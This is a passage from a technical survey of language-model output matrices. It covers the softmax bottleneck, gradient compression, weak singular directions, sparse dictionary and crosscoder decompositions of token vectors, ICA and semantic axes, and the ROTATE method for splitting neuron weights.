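In the toy model, the hidden state $(h_1,h_2)$ gives the logits $(h_1+h_2,\,h_1,\,0,\,-h_1)$. The logit of *bowl* is always halfway between those of *glass* and *the*, which means

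$$p_{bowl}=\sqrt{p_{glass}\;p_{the}}.$$

The model can't give *glass* and *the* probabilities above one third each, because *bowl* would then also be above one third and the three would sum to more than 1. It also can't make *bowl* the single most likely token.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) points to a similar case with real words. If the vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". The model then can't give both "king" and "woman" a probability above 25%, even when they are the only words that fit the context.

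However, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two coordinates are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any precision, if the token vectors can take any value. If the vectors lie around a circle, pointing the hidden state at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability towards 1. *Bowl* fails in the toy model because its vector is midway between those of *glass* and *the*. In a real model, the final normalization restricts the hidden state's length, so the model would need other directions to take up the length that these two coordinates don't use.

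Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this to the probabilities of several top tokens, and a 2022 study in which Grivas and colleagues rarely found unreachable rankings in real models. The rank limit therefore seems to affect a model's top choices less than it affects the exact shape of the whole distribution.

### The same narrowness during training

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Backpropagation multiplies these gradients by the output matrix to get one number per coordinate of the hidden state, and the earlier layers receive only those numbers. Godey and Artzi argue that this compression slows training.

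Suppose the correct token in the toy model is *glass*. The gradient over the logits is (0.64, −0.76, 0.09, 0.03), so the best small update would raise *glass* slightly more than it lowers *cup*. The gradient at the hidden state is (−0.15, 0.64). A step against this gradient changes the logits by (−0.49, 0.15, 0, −0.15), which mostly lowers *cup* and raises *glass* only a little.

In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's length lies in directions that the output matrix discards. The kept and discarded parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. The kept part therefore still has 31% of the gradient's length when the discarded part has 95%, and 14% when the discarded part has 99%. This is consistent with the cosine similarities they report between the full gradient and the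 kept part, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3. For comparison, a random 4,096-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 dimensions would keep about 18% of the length.

To test the effect on training, researchers trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same layers and a hidden size of 4,096, but their output step first mapped the hidden state to a vector whose width ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss about 16 times faster. Even doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

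This experiment can't separate the two bottlenecks, because a narrower output step also limits which distributions the model can express. To separate them, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated, which a model with a hidden size of 2 could express. A model with a hidden size of 576 learned the language when it had 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked properly. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol. The amount of training text was the same for both vocabularies, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the small one and 300 times in the large one. Repeating the experiment with the same number of examples per symbol would settle whether this matters.

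Output layers designed to avoid the rank limit, such as mixtures of softmaxes, still compress the gradient, because any function that computes the logits from $d$ numbers passes back a gradient with only $d$ numbers. Godey and Artzi tried three ways to reduce this compression without redesigning the output layer, and all three slowed training.

Godey and Artzi's later design, described in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), did better. It adds a second output path that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. The gradient from this path doesn't have to pass through the output matrix. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with this path reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 times faster with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only a short window. Easier copying explains some of the gain, but the models also improved on tokens they didn't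 copy, which fits the gradient argument.

### Weak directions that change the prediction

A natural way to use the decomposition is to treat strong directions as important and ignore weak ones. Xu tested this approach in ten base models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

Each model read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the token after the last one. Xu used 512 of the documents to calculate the average normalized hidden state $\mu$, and the other 1,024 to measure effects. The directions were in twenty bands of 5% each, so the bottom band had 26 directions in the smallest Pythia model and 205 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each document, Xu replaced the part of the normalized hidden state $u$ in a band with the average:

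$$\delta u=-P_b\,(u-\mu),$$

where $P_b$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in band $b$. This removes what distinguishes the document in that band and leaves everything else alone. Xu held the normalization scale fixed.

For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band. The hidden state often varies more in the bottom band than in a random subspace, so Xu also rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change. Otherwise, the bottom band could seem important only because its change was larger.

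Changes in the bottom band had 0.09 to 0.29 times the logit distance of random changes of equal length. But on average, they increased the loss several times as much, and the resulting predictions had several times the KL divergence from the original (for example, 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B). Replacing the bottom band's component raised the average loss by 0.17 to 1.23, depending on the model.

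The ratio of the Fisher term to the logit distance shows where in the spectrum this happens. Across most bands, the ratio is within a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in every model. Xu also found this peak at earlier token positions, on code and in two instruction-tuned models, in all 56 combinations tested.

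In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band's component raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75, at least as much as replacing the bottom band's did, so a high ratio doesn't make the bottom band the most important. The top band raises the loss by changing the logits a lot, while the bottom band changes them little, but its changes affect the loss more for their size.

The averages also hide a large spread between documents:

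| Across documents, in the ten models | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents where the bottom band has the higher Fisher term per unit of logit distance | 83–93% |
| Documents where it has the larger total effect on the prediction | 47–68% |
| Median loss increase beyond that of random changes | −0.13 to 0.02 |
| Share of the total excess loss from the most affected tenth of documents | 63–115% |

(A share above 100% means the excess was negative in the other documents combined.) For a typical document, then, the bottom band matters no more to the loss than random directions. A minority of documents in which it matters a lot raise the average. The most likely token changed in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for random changes.

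Xu got the same overall result when leaving out centring or letting the normalization scale change. Without folding, the effect disappeared in Pythia-70M but not in the other models. In the Qwen3 models, the few near-zero directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the band's change but contributed almost nothing to the logits. Excluding them raised the effect on the prediction to about eight times that of random changes.

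### Why weak directions can matter

A singular value counts every token equally. It is small if the vocabulary as a whole varies little along a direction, even if the few plausible tokens differ a lot there. For a single direction, the strength cancels from the ratio of the two measures:

$$\frac{F}{D}=\frac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the probability-weighted variance. So the ratio depends only on how much the pattern $a_i$ differs between likely tokens.

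With a hidden state of (10, 0), the toy model splits its prediction almost evenly between *cup* and *glass*. A unit step along the strong direction has a logit distance of 3 and a Fisher term of 0.0125, while a unit step along the weak direction has a logit distance of 0.5 and a Fisher term of 0.1125. The weak direction moves the logits one sixth as far but has nine times the effect on the prediction, because it separates the only two likely tokens.

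To check whether real models resemble this, Xu took the difference between the vectors of each document's two most likely tokens, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and measured how much of it lies in the band:

$$\frac{\lVert P_b(w_1-w_2)\rVert^2}{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2}.$$

The weak direction accounts for 90% of the difference between *cup* and *glass*, but only 14% of the difference over all six pairs of toy tokens. In the real models, the bottom band's share would be 5% for a random direction. Its share is less than 5% for the difference between a random pair of tokens, and several times 5% for the difference between the two leading candidates. Across the spectrum, the ratio of the leading pair's share to a random pair's rises with the ratio of the Fisher term to the logit distance. Changes in the bottom band raised the loss more than random changes did only in documents where the leading pair's share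 in that band was above about 5%.

Most of this comes from how common the tokens are, not from the particular context. Pairs that Xu drew according to the tokens' average probability already had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs. The actual leading candidates had only 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of these probability-drawn pairs. So the weak directions seem to contain many of the distinctions among common tokens in general.

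Xu also tested whether these directions help determine the model's choice between candidate tokens, by taking the replacement from another document whose top token was the first document's second choice. For the median document, this closed 15–54% of the log-odds gap between the two documents in nine models, beyond what random replacements closed. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive.

The *cup* and *glass* example oversimplifies the effect. Only 27–51% of the bottom band's excess KL divergence came from probability moving between the two leading candidates. A larger part in most models, 44–64%, came from probability moving between the pair and all other tokens. In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the old second choice replaced it less often than under random changes. So disturbing the bottom band often brings in a third token rather than just swapping the first two.

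Softening the prediction removes the effect, as the account implies. At a softmax temperature of 0.5, the bottom band's KL divergence was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At a temperature of 8, where many tokens had similar probabilities, this ratio was 0.09 to 0.30, almost the same as the ratio of the logit distances.

To explain why training would put these distinctions in weak directions, Xu points to theoretical work on simplified models. In those models, training keeps enlarging the part of the output weights that excludes implausible tokens, while the odds among plausible tokens settle at finite values. If the same happens in language models, the distinctions among plausible tokens would end up in the weak directions. The data fit this prediction, but they don't show that the strong directions mainly exclude implausible tokens.

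### The cost of deleting weak directions

Some compression methods shrink a matrix by deleting the directions with the smallest singular values, which keeps the new matrix as close as possible to the old one. Xu deleted the 5%, 10% and 20% of the output matrix's directions with the smallest singular values, without retraining, and replaced the lost component with its average. This raised the loss more than deleting random directions did, in every model and at every percentage. At 20%, the difference in loss was between 0.11 and 1.24.

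Choosing which directions to delete by the Fisher term that their removal causes on the calibration documents worked much better. At 20% deletion, this method raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random deletion. At most 27% of the directions it chose were also chosen by the singular value ranking.

A third method did better still in most models, although it doesn't account for which tokens are likely. It deletes whatever causes the least error in the logits on real hidden states, so it takes account of how much the hidden state varies in each direction. In eight of the ten models, the hidden state's changes in the bottom band had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of its changes in a random subspace of the same size. Deleting a weak direction can therefore harm predictions if the direction separates likely tokens or if the hidden state varies a lot along it, and singular values measure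 neither property.

### Does this contradict the null space finding?

Entropy neurons work because they write to an effective null space, where even a large vector barely changes the logits. Xu's results seem to conflict with this, since both studies look at the weakest singular directions and prepare the matrix in the same way. But they measured different things:

| | Stolfo and colleagues | Xu |
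|---|---|---|
| Directions | 12 of 768 in GPT-2 Small, 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B | The weakest 5%, e.g. 205 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Singular values | Close to zero in GPT-2 Small | On average, 31–41% of the overall mean when squared |
| What changes | One neuron's activation | The hidden state's whole component in the band |
| Normalization scale | Free in one run, fixed in the other | Fixed, with a check where it is free |
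| Main measure | Share of a neuron's effect on the loss that goes through the scale | Effect on logits, prediction and loss compared with random changes |

The size of the subspace matters most. Five percent of GPT-2 Small's directions would be 38, about three times as many as its null space contains. In most of Xu's models, the singular values decline smoothly and the bottom band isn't close to null. A typical direction in that band still moves the logits about 60% as far as an average direction does, so it can still affect the prediction considerably.

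The contradiction couldn't arise in a true null space, because the Fisher term is at most a quarter of the logit distance. It reaches that limit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens. So while the scale is fixed, a change that hardly moves the logits can't change the prediction much. The near-zero directions in Qwen3 behave this way, since removing them from the comparison made the band's effect stronger.

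The two studies also agree on the models they share, Pythia 410M and 1B. In both models, most of the effect of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found bypasses the scale and goes directly through the logits, the route Xu measured. Xu didn't test GPT-2. Running the comparison in GPT-2 on the 12 null directions, and separately on the 26 next weakest, would show whether the direct effect begins where the null space ends.

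Cancedda had seen signs of the same effect in 2024. That study removed bands of singular directions from the hidden state of LLaMA-2 models after one layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 prompts. Removing the weakest 5% after an early layer raised the loss a lot, mostly because it disrupted attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that attention heads attend to when there is no useful information to bring in. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward layer adds a very long vector to the first token's hidden state, and this vector lies almost entirely in the weak directions. When the weakest 5% was left intact, removing the next-weakest 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

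Attention sinks can't explain damage after the last layer, because no attention heads remain to use them. But Xu notes that in Cancedda's results, removing the weakest band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. Cancedda didn't match the lengths of the two changes, so the loss may have risen more only because removing the band made a larger change. Xu rules out this explanation by comparing changes of equal length.

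The HARP paper, which introduces a method for detecting false statements by language models, reports that removing the weakest 5% of directions preserves the ranking of the top tokens. But when Xu made the same removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the difference.

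The first check for a neuron that writes mostly to weak directions is whether the singular values there are close to zero. If they aren't, the neuron may favour one likely token over another, even if its vocabulary effect looks negligible. Calculating the KL divergence on real text, with the scale held fixed, would show whether it does.

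## Decomposing the output matrix into features shared by groups of tokens

Singular value decomposition gives at most one direction per coordinate of the hidden state (768 in GPT-2 Small), and the directions must be perpendicular. A vocabulary has many more groups of related tokens, such as years, plural verbs, words for containers and tokens that begin with a capital letter. The groups overlap, and each token belongs to only a few of them. A singular direction has a value for every token, so it usually mixes several groups.

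A sparse dictionary has neither restriction. It is a list of directions, called features, that can be many times longer than the hidden state, and it rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. For the toy model, three features in a two-dimensional space are enough:

| Feature | Direction | Tokens that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | cup, glass |
| 2 | (0, 1) | cup |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | the |

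The vector of *cup* is the sum of features 1 and 2. The vector of *bowl* is zero, so it includes no features. All the weights here are 1. The dictionaries described below don't allow negative weights, so *the* has its own feature instead of a weight of −1 on feature 1.

### How a feature changes the logits

Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $z_{t,i}$ the weight of token $t$ on it. The token's vector is then

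$$u_t=b+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i+r_t,$$

where $b$ is an offset shared by all tokens and $r_t$ is the residual, the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The dot product with the normalized hidden state gives the logit:

$$u_t\cdot\tilde h=b\cdot\tilde h+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h)+r_t\cdot\tilde h.$$

The offset shifts every logit equally, so it can be ignored. When $d_i\cdot\tilde h$ rises by one, the logit of each token in feature $i$ rises by that token's weight in the feature.

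A neuron's effect splits up in the same way. With activation $n$ and normalization scale $s$, the neuron changes the logit of token $t$ through feature $i$ by

$$\frac{n}{s}\,z_{t,i}\;d_i\cdot(\gamma\odot w_{out}).$$

LayerNorm requires first subtracting the average of the output weights' coordinates. The toy neuron with output weights (1, −1) has dot products of 1, −1 and −1 with the three features. It raises *cup* by 1 through feature 1 and lowers it by 1 through feature 2, so its total effect on *cup* is zero.

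Moving the hidden state along a feature's direction can also affect tokens outside that feature's group. In the toy example, moving one unit along feature 1 raises the logits of *cup* and *glass* by 1, but also lowers the logit of *the* by 1, because feature 3 points the opposite way. Multiplying the whole output matrix by $d_i$ gives the effect on every token.

### Explaining a single logit difference

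He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted such dictionaries to the output matrices of models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted the average token vector from each token's vector, scaled each result to length 1, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network converts a vector into a long list of weights, keeps only the largest (256 in the main experiments), and rebuilds the vector from those. For Qwen3.5-2B, the list has 65,536 entries, 32 for each coordinate of the hidden state. The training loss also includes the relative error in the logit of the model's top token, because equally large errors in two token vectors can change the logits by very different amounts.

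After the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" is 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The feature contributions to this difference add up to 20.43, leaving a residual of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects. The logit of "bug" alone couldn't show this, because every sense of the word shares one token vector.

He and colleagues tested the method on 8,009 logit differences in six models. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it had the correct sign and its error was less than half the original difference. Depending on the model, 72–81% of reconstructions from the features alone succeeded, compared with 58–67% for the best of six simpler methods.

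The features also distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per sense identified the intended sense in new contexts with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when the training labels were shuffled and 96% for a classifier on the full hidden state. The features therefore concentrate most of the hidden state's information about word sense in a few numbers that a person can interpret.

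Tokens from different languages can also share a feature. Two variants of the logit lens, one fitted on English text and the other on Chinese, each transformed the same hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B before applying the output matrix. The English variant predicted "London" and the Chinese variant predicted "伦敦", but the same feature contributed most to both. Across all cases where the variants disagreed on the top token, they shared the largest contributing feature 44% of the time.

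### One dictionary for a whole training run

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a single dictionary to every token vector at 32 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Sharing one dictionary makes it easier to follow a feature over time, because separate dictionaries would number their features differently. The method, which they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding, needs only the saved weights.

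At each checkpoint $k$, they subtract the average token vector and divide the matrix by one overall scale, which gives a vector $x_t^{(k)}$ for each token. The dictionary combines a token's vectors from all checkpoints into one shared code:

$$z_t=\sum_k\left(x_t^{(k)}E^{(k)}+b_E^{(k)}\right).$$

The code has one entry per feature, and $E^{(k)}$ and $b_E^{(k)}$ are learned. Each feature also has a direction $d_i^{(k)}$ at each checkpoint, which can turn, grow or shrink. A gate then decides whether the token uses the feature at that checkpoint:

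$$a_{t,i}^{(k)}=\begin{cases}z_{t,i}&\text{if } z_{t,i}\,\lVert d_i^{(k)}\rVert>\theta_i\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat x_t^{(k)}=b_D^{(k)}+\sum_i a_{t,i}^{(k)}\,d_i^{(k)}.$$

For example, suppose a token's code for a feature is 2 and the threshold $\theta_i$ is 0.5. If the feature's direction has length 0.1 early in training, the product is 0.2, so the gate stays closed and the token doesn't use the feature. Once the length reaches 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the gate opens. If the gate depended only on the code, it would be in the same state at every checkpoint.

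With $V$ tokens and $K$ checkpoints, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{VK}\sum_{t,k}\lVert x_t^{(k)}-\hat x_t^{(k)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\bar q_i\left(1+\frac{\bar q_i}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \bar q_i=\frac{1}{VK}\sum_{t,k}\tanh\left(c\,a_{t,i}^{(k)}\lVert d_i^{(k)}\rVert\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes features according to how often tokens use them, where $\bar q_i$ is a soft count of use. With $c=1$, as in the main dictionaries, a contribution of length 6 is penalized hardly more than one of length 3, because tanh levels off at 1. The penalty therefore reduces the number of contributions without shrinking the large ones. The factor in brackets raises the penalty for features that many tokens use. With $\alpha=0.01$, it doubles the penalty for a feature whose soft count is 1%.

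The shared code is a strong assumption because it allows tokens to join or leave a feature only in a fixed order. A token with a code of 1 can't use a feature at a checkpoint where a token with a code of 2 doesn't use it. If the relative importance of the words in a group changed during training, the dictionary would need several features to describe the change.

| Model | Features | Share of variance explained | Features per token vector |
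|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.920 | 1.17% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.861 | 2.10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.808 | 2.26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 0.853 | 1.70% |

For Pythia-1B, this means about 517 features per token vector. Principal component analysis (singular value decomposition of the centred matrix) would need to keep roughly 1,360 to 1,660 of its 2,048 components for the same fit, and every token would use all the components kept.

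### Changes early in training

To find when the output matrix changes most, He and colleagues combined six measures, including how fast the features' directions turn and how much their lengths change. In all three Pythia models, the combined score peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. Scores this high were rare when they shifted each measure in time independently (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo-2-7B peaks at 1–3% of its first training stage, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

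Over roughly the same period, the token vectors begin to reflect word categories. The researchers trained linear probes on the output matrix of Pythia-160M to recognize 35 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Some of the accuracy came from variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", appearing in both the training and test sets. Keeping all variants of a word in the same set lowered the final median to 84%, and one category, nouns for relations, stayed at chance throughout.

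This timing matters for anyone who uses logits to date when a model learned something. Between two checkpoints, a token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\tilde h\cdot u_t+\tilde h\cdot\Delta u_t+\Delta\tilde h\cdot\Delta u_t,$$

so the change can come from the hidden state, the output matrix, or both. Swapping the output matrix while keeping the hidden state isolates the middle term.

After "The keys to the cabinet", multiplying Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 by the output matrix from that step gives "is" a higher score than "are", while using the final output matrix gives "are" the higher score. Over 320 such prompts, the final matrix raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Rotating the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%. Rotation doesn't change how the token vectors are arranged relative to each other, so the gain also depends on how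 the final matrix is oriented relative to the hidden states. However, the rotation was fitted to the whole vocabulary at once, so it could have distorted the difference between "are" and "is", the only one that matters here.

Probes give clearer evidence that the output matrix can lag behind the hidden state. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the hidden state classified the subject as singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. The model had caught up by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the lag may have been short.

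Swaps on ordinary text also suggest a lag, but mostly outside English. For hidden states from step 256 of Pythia-1B, swapping in the output matrix from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Only 2.3% of that text was English, and on English the same swap raised the loss by 0.73. The best swap for English lowered the loss by only 0.05.

To test whether the output matrix's own learning rate affects the timing, the researchers trained small models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The models had the same initial weights and data order, and three of them differed only in this learning rate:

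| Learning rate of the output matrix | Median step at which features peak | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times the usual | 128 | 3.405 |
| Usual | 64 | 3.381 |
| 4 times the usual | 32 | 3.369 |

At step 128, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 below that of the model with the usual rate, but by the end the difference had almost disappeared. In the slowest model, step-256 hidden states did best with the step-512 matrix, which lowered the loss by 0.91. This gain remained after the rotation that removed the gain on "The keys to the cabinet". In the fastest model, each checkpoint's hidden states did best with that checkpoint's own matrix. Since the runs differ in only one setting, they are good evidence that the learning rate shifts the timing in a model of this size. But each setting had only one run, and the output matrix holds 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in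 Pythia-1B.

### Removing a few features, or keeping only those

A feature that contributes to a logit difference may still be unnecessary for the right answer. He et al. tested this with hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B and the dictionary's reconstruction of the final output matrix. For each task, they used half of the prompts to pick the eight features that most favoured the correct answer over one wrong alternative. They then scored the other half twice, once with those eight features removed and once with only those eight kept. As a control, they removed eight random features of similar length and frequency that also favoured the correct answer.

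| Task | All features | Eight removed | Eight random ones removed | Only the eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" → are | 90.0% | 48.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| "84 is greater than" → 64 | 51.2% | 8.4% | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| "Ryan and Adam went to the store. Ryan gave the pen to" → Adam | 42.9% | 39.4% | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| "The capital of France is" → Paris | 23.1% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 92.3% |

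Verb agreement gives the strongest result, because the reconstructed matrix does the task well until the eight features are removed. In the number task, the eight features favour the right answer but other features cancel them, so accuracy starts near 50% and falls far below it when the eight are removed. The names task shows no small set of important features.

The last column is weaker evidence because the researchers chose these features because they favoured the right answer, and both halves of the prompts share the same answer tokens. The capitals task has only 13 test prompts, and the wrong alternative is usually "Paris", so features that lower the score for "Paris" could account for most of the 92.3%.

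In another test, the researchers removed the eight directions from the hidden state and used the model's original step-1,000 matrix instead of the reconstructed one. Verb agreement fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, even though the removed part was at most 1% of the hidden state's length. The weak singular directions that Xu studied can have a similarly outsized effect.

### Independent components and semantic axes

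Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data is far from normally distributed, for reasons similar to those for using kurtosis to find prediction neurons. ICA first centres the data and rescales it so that every direction has the same variance (called whitening), then rotates it to make the values along each axis as non-normal as possible.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies ICA to the hidden states of three models and to their input embedding matrices. Liu and Han report that the embedding components reflect how words are organized. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so its result also describes the output matrix. ICA takes less compute than training a dictionary, but it doesn't always converge. On a million hidden states per layer, the standard procedure gave an acceptable fit for 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling each hidden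 state to length 1 raised this to 8, and also accepting fits where 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10.

Whitening would enlarge the directions in GPT-2 Small's effective null space to match the others, so a component could look highly selective and still have almost no effect on the prediction. Multiplying the original output matrix by the component's direction, scaled to length 1, would show how little it changes the logits.

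Kozlowski and colleagues started from meanings instead. To build an axis such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms, scaled the difference between the two vectors in each pair to length 1, and averaged these differences. They built 28 axes from the embedding matrices of Gemma-3 models and measured the cosine similarity between 301 words and each axis. The correlations between these similarities and human ratings of the same words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

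The axes overlap a lot. Three principal components account for 40–55% of the variance in the words' positions on all 28 axes, much as they do in human ratings. Moving a word's embedding along one axis also changed how the model described the word on other axes, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. For example, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model describe it as kinder. Whitening the matrix beforehand reduced the correlation with human ratings by about 20%. This counts against ICA's assumption that useful directions are uncorrelated, at least for evaluative meanings like these.

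| Method | Number of directions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | At most one per coordinate | Directions are perpendicular, and their importance depends on the whole vocabulary |
| Sparse dictionary | Any number the researcher chooses | Each token vector is a sum of a few features |
| ICA | At most one per coordinate | Useful directions have uncorrelated, non-normal values |
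| Semantic axes | One per chosen scale | Antonym pairs for the same scale differ in a similar direction |

### Checking that a feature is not an artefact

A good overall fit is weak evidence about any single feature. The Pythia-1B dictionary has 3.22 billion parameters, nearly as many as the 3.30 billion numbers in the 32 matrices it describes, and its explained variance was measured on the same token vectors used to fit it. The researchers did test eight other checkpoints and got nearly the same fit at six, but all eight were from step 10,000 or later, well after the early reorganization.

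Replacing the output matrix with its reconstruction tests whether the dictionary kept the information the model uses to predict tokens. For Pythia-1B's final checkpoint, the original and reconstructed matrices gave the same top token 70% of the time, although the dictionary explains 86% of the variance across training. One Gemma-4 dictionary from *Sparse Readout Prism* captured most of the variance but kept the top token in only 33% of cases. In the model card for those dictionaries, He and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a decomposition only if its residual is small and its sign is correct for the logits being examined.

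Dictionaries trained from different random starts divide the tokens differently. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues compared three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B. When two of them linked the same tokens to one side of a comparison such as "bug" against "insect", the third recovered 72–75% of those tokens, while a nearest-neighbour search recovered 43–49%. The groups of tokens are therefore more reliable than the individual features.

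The share of features that decay also depends on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features are strong early in training and then decay, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The main dictionary's share is still 25% when restricted to those later steps, so the difference comes from the fit, not the model. The early reorganization is much more consistent across dictionaries, appearing in the same window in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries.

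**Controls.** Random features are a fair comparison only if they could affect the tokens being tested. When He and colleagues matched random features only on length and frequency, removing them changed nothing in 11 of 12 tests, probably because most weren't active for the answer tokens. The table of removals above uses a harder test, in which the random features must also favour the correct answer.

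**Unused tokens.** *Learning to Read Out* fits its dictionaries to every row of the output matrix, including padding rows that correspond to no real token. The vectors of undertrained tokens tend to move in similar directions, so these tokens may get a feature of their own. Such a feature could recur in every refit yet have almost no effect on predictions. Checking how often a feature's top tokens occur in real text would identify such features.

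## Splitting one neuron's output weights into separate concepts

A neuron can act on several unrelated groups of tokens, and a single list of its top tokens then mixes the groups or shows only the strongest. For example, the output weights of neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it seem to combine words for riding, parents and machinery. The methods below break up the neurons' output weights, unlike the dictionaries in the previous section, which break up the token vectors.

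Kurtosis can help find the groups, because mixing groups lowers it. In the earlier 1,000-token vocabulary, a neuron that raises 10 tokens by 1 has a kurtosis of 98. If it raises two groups of 10, the kurtosis falls to 48, and with five groups it falls to 18. A direction that resembles the neuron's output weights but has a much higher kurtosis might isolate one group.

### The ROTATE algorithm

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva turn this idea into an algorithm called ROTATE in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. For a weight vector $w$, it works as follows:

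1. Mask the known undertrained tokens, whose unusual vectors would otherwise attract the search.
2. Draw a random vector $h$ and reflect $w$ with it:
$$v=w-\frac{2\,(w\cdot h)}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h.$$
3. Compute the vocabulary effect of $v$, set the masked tokens to zero, and calculate the kurtosis $K$ of the result, on the scale that subtracts 3.
4. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to minimize
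$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\ln(1+K)+1-\cos(w,v).$$
5. Save $v$ as a "vocabulary channel", and mask every token whose value is more than a set number of standard deviations from the average.
6. Return to step 2 until there are 50 channels, or until the remaining kurtosis is too low.

The first term of the loss rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalizes channels that point away from the neuron. In a grid search, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 and a cutoff of 4 standard deviations worked best.

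A reflection keeps the vector's length, and choosing $h=w-v$ turns $w$ into any other vector $v$ of the same length, so the search can reach every direction. This explains why two reflections, which together make a true rotation, gave almost identical results. In the toy model, $h=(-0.41,-1)$ turns the neuron's output weights (1, −1) into (1.41, 0). With thousands of coordinates, a random $h$ is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so each search starts very close to the neuron's original output weights.

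The masking in step 5 makes the algorithm look for a new direction in each search. Without it, 20 searches from different random starts mostly found the same direction. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried subtracting each channel from the weights before the next search, as some forms of ICA do, but the resulting channels reconstructed the neuron less well.

An earlier section described neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, which has different triggers for its positive and negative activations. ROTATE splits its output weights into channels that include these:

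| Tokens in the channel | Skew | Activation that promotes them |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets and quotation marks in code | +8.7 | Positive |
| Dashes | +6.3 | Positive |
| "negative", "positive" | +4.6 | Positive |
| "wasn't", "weren't", "didn't" | −4.1 | Negative |
| "until", "Till", "hasta", "jusqu" | −4.2 | Negative |
| "wait", "waiting", "waited" | −4.2 | Negative |

The last three groups fit the texts that trigger negative activations, such as "it wasn't until 1817".

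### How well the channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B-it and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some texts that matched it. The main tests used the gate weights, so these tests measure whether channels explain when a neuron is active, not what it writes.

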